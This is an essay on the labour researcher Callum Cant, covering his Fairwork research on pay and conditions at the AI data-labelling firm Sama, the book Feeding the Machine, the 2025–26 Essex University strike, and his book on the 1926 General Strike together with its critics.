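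Senior managers at Sama took part in GPAI and volunteered the company for a study. Muldoon, Cant and colleagues (2023) report the results in *The poverty of ethical AI*, which appeared in a journal issue in 2025. In April and May 2023 the team visited two centres in Nairobi and one in Gulu, in northern Uganda, where they watched people work and interviewed 46 workers and managers. Sama arranged most of the interviews in its own meeting rooms, which makes the workers' complaints more striking. The team also found current and former staff independently and did not reveal their identities to managers.

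Sama's own staff had calculated the 2022 living wage in Kenya at 27,469 shillings a month, about $201. One worker's payslip showed basic pay of 23,805 shillings, about 13% less. All the lowest-paid Ugandan interviewees reported basic pay below Sama's figure for Uganda. A senior manager said that everyone reached the benchmark once benefits and bonuses were included, and blamed part of the gap on inflation.

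Most workers had contracts of one or three months, although managers described yearly ones. When a project shrank, Sama put people "on the bench", where they waited without pay, sometimes for months, for another project. Managers said that at any time about 1,000 people were on the bench and 40,000 others had applied for jobs. Staff worked from 8am to 6pm with an hour of breaks, while software recorded whether they were productive or idle. Those who missed their targets might have to work unpaid on Saturday. Interviewees also described managers who demanded sex in return for jobs, and managers who benched pregnant women shortly before they were due to take paid leave.

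The evidence on whom Sama hired is mixed. Sama's records for Nairobi in early 2023 showed that 70% of the people it hired under its impact criteria had lived on less than $1.90 a day. In Gulu, though, almost every interviewee had a degree, and managers said graduates learned the work faster. Hiring graduates made commercial sense but undercut the reason for impact sourcing.

Sama could fall short of what it advertised and still make workers better off, and many were glad of the job. Muldoon and colleagues cite a randomised trial by MIT researchers in which people who received training and a job at Sama earned 40% more over three years than people who did not. Interviewees who had worked for other outsourcing companies rated Sama among the better ones.

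Muldoon and colleagues blame the market more than the managers. Clients can move data work to another country to save a little money, so a supplier that offers longer contracts and higher wages risks losing business. They conclude that only pressure from organised workers, civil society or regulators can counter this. This explanation fits Sama well, but they did not study its competitors systematically. Their claim that the whole industry has the same problems is based on interviewees' comparisons and other research.

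Some of that pressure came from their own study. Sama scored 0 out of 10 in August 2023, but by December it had agreed to 24 changes and scored 5. According to the article, the changes included a standard contract of 12 months, a living wage before bonuses and systems to end unpaid overtime. The researchers confirmed improvements with some of the workers they had interviewed.

By October 2025 Sama's score had fallen to 3. Fairwork couldn't confirm that the company had carried out seven of the 24 commitments. Twelve-month contracts were still not the default, although Sama now matched contracts to the length of projects. Workers still reported unpaid overtime. In Uganda the salary floor stayed at the living wage Sama had calculated for 2022 until August 2025, when it rose by less than 5%. The company had stopped using its screen-monitoring software.

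The lower score doesn't prove that conditions got worse, because in 2023 Fairwork had given points for promises. Sama also refused access to its sites, so Fairwork found its 32 interviewees through unions, other contacts and social media, which may have attracted people with grievances. But the score of 3 may also be too high. Fairwork awarded the minimum-wage point based on a newly rewritten overtime policy, even though it withheld a point for fair management because Sama's new safeguards had not yet been shown to work.

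Sama scored no points for representation in either assessment. It now has a policy on freedom of association, but it recognises no union or other independent body. "Freedom of speech is there on paper but not in practice", one worker told the researchers. This strongly supports what Cant and his co-authors argued in 2022. Outside pressure led Sama to change its policies and improve some of its practices, but workers who feared being benched could not make it put the remaining changes into practice after the researchers left.

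### *Feeding the Machine*

Graham told NU-Q Views that workers were in tears during Fairwork's pilot study of a data company in Kenya, and that he and two colleagues decided an academic report wasn't enough. Muldoon, Graham and Cant published *Feeding the Machine* in 2024. They call AI an "extraction machine" that takes in human labour, creative work, data and natural resources, which the companies that own it turn into profit. According to Strategy of Refusal's *Three books*, the research behind it took over ten years and included several hundred interviews and thousands of hours in the field.

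The book opens with Mercy, a content moderator in Nairobi who checked posts for Meta and had under a minute for each one. One post was a video of a fatal car crash, and she recognised the victim as her grandfather. Her supervisor sympathised but wanted her to finish the shift, and more footage of the crash kept arriving. Her case is powerful but an odd choice for a book about AI, since under the book's own typology her job counts as AI data work only if it fed into an AI system.

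"Extraction" has a similar problem. The word is useful for showing that AI depends on many people and places, but less useful for deciding what to do about each. It covers an annotator on low pay, an artist whose work a company copies without paying, and a data centre that uses a great deal of water. All three may serve the same companies, but the annotator needs a better contract, the artist needs control over copying, and neither remedy would reduce the use of water.

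Ethics Unwrapped, an ethics site at the University of Texas, recommended the book and called its authors deeply knowledgeable, but noted that they are at least mildly sceptical of AI's potential to improve the world. A defender of outsourcing could object that data work is better than the alternatives, and the trial at Sama supports this. In their article on Sama, the authors accept that the jobs changed some people's lives. They reply that the company advertised a better deal to investors and recruits than workers got, and that directors in North America could earn about 125 times an annotator's salary. That is a fair answer to Sama's marketing, but the authors don't call for closing every such company, which would leave many workers worse off.

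More recent accounts mostly agree with the book about working conditions. Yang (2026) describes a growing workforce that prepares data for banks, insurers, hospitals and defence agencies, often on exploitative terms. In its 2025 ratings of 16 online work platforms, which also offer other kinds of work, Fairwork found that only six had contracts that fairly reflected the job. Six formally recognised the right to organise, up from two the year before, but none could show that it was bargaining with workers (Workplace Insight's *Online gig economy is failing to meet even the most basic labour*).

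The workforce is more varied than Mercy's story suggests. Privacy International's *Humans in the AI loop* distinguishes the more common microworkers from a smaller group of specialists, such as doctors who label medical data and lawyers who label legal answers. WageIndicator's *Ghostwork* says that about 8% of platform data workers depend on the work as their main income, and that they suffer most from poor conditions. Others do it to top up their earnings or as a pastime. Those figures don't cover employees at companies like Sama, but they suggest that Sama's staff may not be typical of everyone who trains AI.

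Cant, Muldoon and Graham want stronger workers' organisations, public pressure and laws that hold companies responsible for their suppliers. The Sama article cites Germany's Supply Chain Act, in force since 2023, which requires companies to look for human rights risks among their suppliers and allows fines of up to €8 million. Graham puts particular emphasis on buyers. He told NU-Q Views that individual consumers have very little power over AI companies, but that universities, student groups and unions could require better working conditions when they buy from them.

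Fairwork now offers certificates to companies at the top of the supply chain if they open their suppliers to inspection. The scheme could reach the clients whose budgets and deadlines shape conditions at suppliers like Sama. But it shares some of the weakness that Cant and his co-authors found in corporate ethics codes, because it is voluntary and a company with something to hide can decline to take part. Sama invited Fairwork in for the first study but refused the researchers entry for the second.

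## Essex, the General Strike book and the move to union organising

Cant next worked at the University of Essex as a senior lecturer in management, and served on the branch committee of the University and College Union (UCU). The university formally recognises UCU, which bargains for its academics and senior professional staff, whereas Sama's workers had no union that the company would deal with.

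He taught business strategy, the international business environment, innovation and sustainability, and career management, according to the University of Essex. He also remained a research affiliate of the Oxford Internet Institute. He described his research as the study of "an ongoing systemic destabilisation" from the workers' point of view. A strike he photographed in August 2026 illustrates this. Bus drivers at Wood Green in north London had walked out over the heat they had to work in, on a day that reached 35°C.

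Two articles from these years discuss other writers. In *The Mirage of Polycrisis* (2025), Cant criticises the historian Adam Tooze, who popularised the word "polycrisis" for several crises that interact and worsen one another, an idea Cant considers a mirage. In the article on Harry Braverman, Woodcock and colleagues claim that his account of the labour process can be read through class composition, which adds workers' own struggles to a history that usually focuses on managers.

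### The dispute of 2025–26

According to Essex UCU, in 2024–25 Cant was the branch's membership and recruitment officer, a voluntary post on a committee that members elect each year. On 2 December 2025 the university announced that it would cut 20% of jobs and close its Southend campus. Essex UCU's *Redundancies* puts the cuts at 400 jobs.

Calling a strike at Essex took ten weeks, whereas Deliveroo's riders had been able to call one in an evening. In his captions in Strategy of Refusal's *The Death of a University*, Cant writes that the branch had agreed to ballot members before the formal redundancy notice, but ended up balloting over Christmas and New Year. Its first strike day, 12 February 2026, fell after the legal consultation period had ended. Cant put this down to "bureaucratic failures". Unison, another union at the university, had not balloted its members, so UCU struck alone. It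 held 16 strike days. Turnout was very high in the first few weeks, but only a core of strikers remained by the last day, 23 April, when teaching was about to finish for the summer and the strikers were losing most of their leverage.

Staff also tried to pressure the university's leadership. Essex UCU's *Vote of no confidence* (2026) records that more than 400 people attended a joint union meeting on 15 April and 97% voted for a motion of no confidence. The motion's complaints included inconsistent staff numbers, poor consultation and the lack of a business case for closing Southend, where many students came from local families on low incomes. It called for the vice-chancellor's resignation, a halt to compulsory redundancies and a new consultation. Such votes don't bind a university, and in July Essex UCU was still asking members to help fight the cuts and had announced no settlement.

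In May 2026 the University of Essex's staff page and Jacobin's author page still listed Cant as a senior lecturer at the university. In August his photo series on the dispute ended with the caption "The photographer receives a redundancy notice", but by 5 December the front page of his site no longer listed the series. Strategy of Refusal now lists him as an industrial organiser with the National Education Union, which represents teachers and other education staff.

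### Going back to the places of 1926

Cant wrote *The Future in Our Past* with Matthew Lee for the centenary of the General Strike of May 1926. They pair the history of the strike in the South Wales coalfield, the London docklands and the railway town of Swindon with visits to the same areas today. Red Medicine, the podcast that released *When Workers Nearly Overthrew the British State*, planned to record further conversations about work and organising at events around the country.

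They chose communities where "the struggle burned brightest", in the words of Verso Books' *Is a General Strike possible today?* (2026). This is a good way to see what has disappeared, but less useful for finding where unions might grow next, since a town that was quiet in 1926 could easily have more union members now than an old pit village.

Bedlinog, in South Wales, was once so left-wing that it was known as a "Little Moscow". Cant and Lee met someone in the pub who said they had never met a communist. In *A Very British Revolt*, Merrick (2026) recounts locals saying that growing up there meant joining the army, learning a trade or taking drugs. Many people now work far from the village or find jobs through apps, and some make good money. Contractors cancel bookings when they want a long weekend, much as miners used to skip work on "Saint Monday" after payday. Cant and Lee think people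 in Bedlinog have lost faith in doing anything about capitalism together, rather than come round to it. They think this loss of faith draws people to Reform UK, Nigel Farage's right-wing populist party.

In London, Cant and Lee waited outside McDonald's branches and "dark kitchens", which cook only for delivery, to help organise couriers and drivers. One courier they met, originally from Bangladesh, had taken part in wildcat strikes on the Isle of Dogs, according to Cambridge Literary Festival's *The 1926 General Strike* (2026). An Uber driver who organises for the IWGB tries to talk to at least one fellow worker about the union every day. The book compares app workers to dockers, who also waited around for work and were paid by the job. The dockers' eventual success is encouraging for couriers who have been told that casual workers can't win, but it was slow. Dockers first organised in large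 numbers in the 1880s and only won a guaranteed minimum wage after Labour came to power in 1945.

Swindon's huge railway works closed in 1986. Honda built cars in the town for decades before leaving, and developers are now putting up warehouses on its site. Cant and Lee talked to Erblin, a construction worker there who used to be an Amazon delivery driver. He commutes two hours each way and hardly sees his daughters during the week.

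### The nine days

The General Strike began as a dispute in the coal industry. In 1925 Winston Churchill, then chancellor, returned the pound to the gold standard at a rate that made British exports more expensive. Mine owners wanted to offset this by cutting miners' pay and lengthening their working day. Rail and transport unions threatened to strike alongside the miners, and the government postponed the dispute by subsidising miners' wages for nine months. It used those months to recruit special constables and organise volunteers to break a strike. The Trades Union Congress (TUC) did very little to prepare, and its planning committee first met on 28 April 1926, six days before the strike began.

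When the subsidy ended, the owners locked the miners out. From 4 May workers in transport, printing and heavy industry struck in support, and fewer than one in twenty passenger trains ran. Nearly three million people eventually took part. Troops with fixed bayonets marched through the East End of London to protect food convoys. In Brighton about 300 police, most on horseback, charged pickets and residents, according to Marsden's *Trotsky, Stalin and the 1926 British General Strike* (2026).

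On 12 May, just as engineers and shipbuilders were joining, the TUC's leaders went to Downing Street. The prime minister, Stanley Baldwin, would not see them until they called off the strike. They called it off and got nothing in return. Merrick notes that more people were on strike the following day than on any day before. The miners held out alone until November, when hunger forced them back on the owners' terms.

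### Could the strike have continued?

Cant and Lee call 1926 "a turning point at which history failed to turn", and they don't think the defeat was inevitable. They blame the union leaders first, arguing that officials who had become "trade unionists by trade" panicked when strikers began to produce leaders of their own. They call Jimmy Thomas, the railway workers' general secretary, "scab-in-chief".

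In a review reproduced in the University of Southampton's *The General Strike, May 1926* (2026), the historian Florence Sutcliffe-Braithwaite finds this view of people's motives too narrow. The TUC's leaders feared that strikers would run out of money or be shot by troops, and only the miners' union had the funds and organisation to stay out for weeks. She also cites evidence, found by the historian Jonathan Schneer, that Thomas had bet on share prices falling. A general strike could have made him rich, yet he did everything he could to prevent it.

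That is good evidence that Thomas wasn't acting out of greed, but it doesn't rule out that he feared his own members. He had warned that a strike might "create a revolutionary state of affairs". A union leader could fear this because he would lose control or because people would get killed, and he would call off the strike either way.

Cant and Lee are more concerned with whether anyone could have kept the strike going without the TUC. They think only the Communist Party could have, and that its main mistake was not building or linking up rank-and-file organisations before or during the strike. The party expected the TUC to give in, and assumed that workers would learn from the defeat and turn to the Communists for new leadership. Cant and Lee object that this meant accepting defeat in advance and then trying to organise workers at the worst possible moment, just after they had lost. During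 the strike the party called for "all power" to the TUC's General Council. It didn't urge local strike committees to hold emergency conferences and take over until 13 May. Cant and Lee say this call was right but came far too late.

The numbers on 13 May support them up to a point, since strikers had plainly not given up. But many were resisting employers who had tried to cut their pay or refused to take activists back, and people may stay out for a few days over such disputes without being ready to fight the government for another month. The party was also tiny. Marsden puts its membership at about 6,000, or one Communist for every 500 strikers, and police arrested at least 1,200 of its members. Better preparation might have kept some towns out for longer, but it is much less likely that it would have kept the whole country out.

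### The charge of syndicalism

The fiercest criticism of the book has come from Trotskyists, followers of Stalin's defeated rival Leon Trotsky. In the World Socialist Web Site's *Two syndicalists gut the 1926 General Strike of its political lessons* (2026), Thomas Scripps accuses Cant and Lee of syndicalism, which means relying on unions and strikes, rather than a political party, to change society. He says this leaves them unable to explain the strike's defeat or tell workers what to do next.

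In 1925 Soviet and British trade unionists set up a joint body, the Anglo-Russian Committee. Scripps argues that Stalin wanted to use it to stay on good terms with the British union leaders, so the British Communists were never going to turn workers against them. On this view, the new slogan of 13 May came late because the party's policy could not have produced it in time. Cant and Lee don't mention Stalin, and they mention Trotsky only once, in a footnote where they say he put "far too much emphasis" on the committee and on Soviet foreign policy.

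This is a real gap, because Cant and Lee say what the Communists failed to build, and readers will want to know why they failed. If the reason was partly an instruction from abroad, organising harder in the workplace would not have been enough.

The label fits less well, since strict syndicalists would hardly say that the strike's only hope was a political party. Cant and Lee do distrust parties that arrive with a plan, and they dismiss ideas "dreamt up by intellectuals external to the working class". They want leadership to come from a "vanguard" of workers, "the militant minority who turn single sparks into prairie fires". When this minority is advancing, they write, even revolutionary parties have to run to keep up. The World Socialist Web Site compares them to the Russian "Economists", whom Lenin attacked for trailing behind the workers instead of leading them.

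Marsden, who leads the Socialist Equality Party in Britain, makes much the same criticism, but one of the sources he cites supports Cant and Lee. George Hardy was acting secretary of the National Minority Movement, the Communists' network of militant trade unionists, during the strike. He wrote in his memoirs that the main thing in preparing for action was to develop "a class-conscious leadership among the rank and file". Marsden also accepts that Trotsky's policy would not have guaranteed victory.

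### Organising now

Cant and Lee are more convincing about 1926 than about what to do today. They admit that on their travels they "have not found a united and experienced vanguard", only small sparks that are sometimes coordinated but often die out in isolation. They advise militants to stay active and prepare for "the next surge", because nobody can tell when the mass of workers will join in.

The World Socialist Web Site calls this airy optimism, and it is rather vague, since an organiser could follow the advice for thirty years without finding out whether it was wrong. But their history does contain a more definite lesson, that members in different workplaces need to be in touch before a dispute starts so that they can carry on if their leaders stop. Such links could have helped London's couriers in 2024. According to Sutcliffe-Braithwaite's review, their strikes disrupted Deliveroo but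 soon faded, and differences in migration status divided the riders. At Essex, links between UCU and Unison members might have helped both unions to ballot in time, though they would not have helped with the end of term.

Sutcliffe-Braithwaite calls the book's politics vanguardist but thinks its portraits of people and places are "subtle and perceptive". She also points out that British unions were the strongest in the world in 1926, but today are strong only in the public sector, and not very strong even there.

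In his new job Cant works in that sector, where an organiser starts with more members than he had at Deliveroo. He is also a critic of union officials who now works for a union. He can help members in different schools get to know each other and plan together, work that he and Lee say the Communists neglected. It would be harder for him to help those members continue a strike that the union, his employer, had called off.
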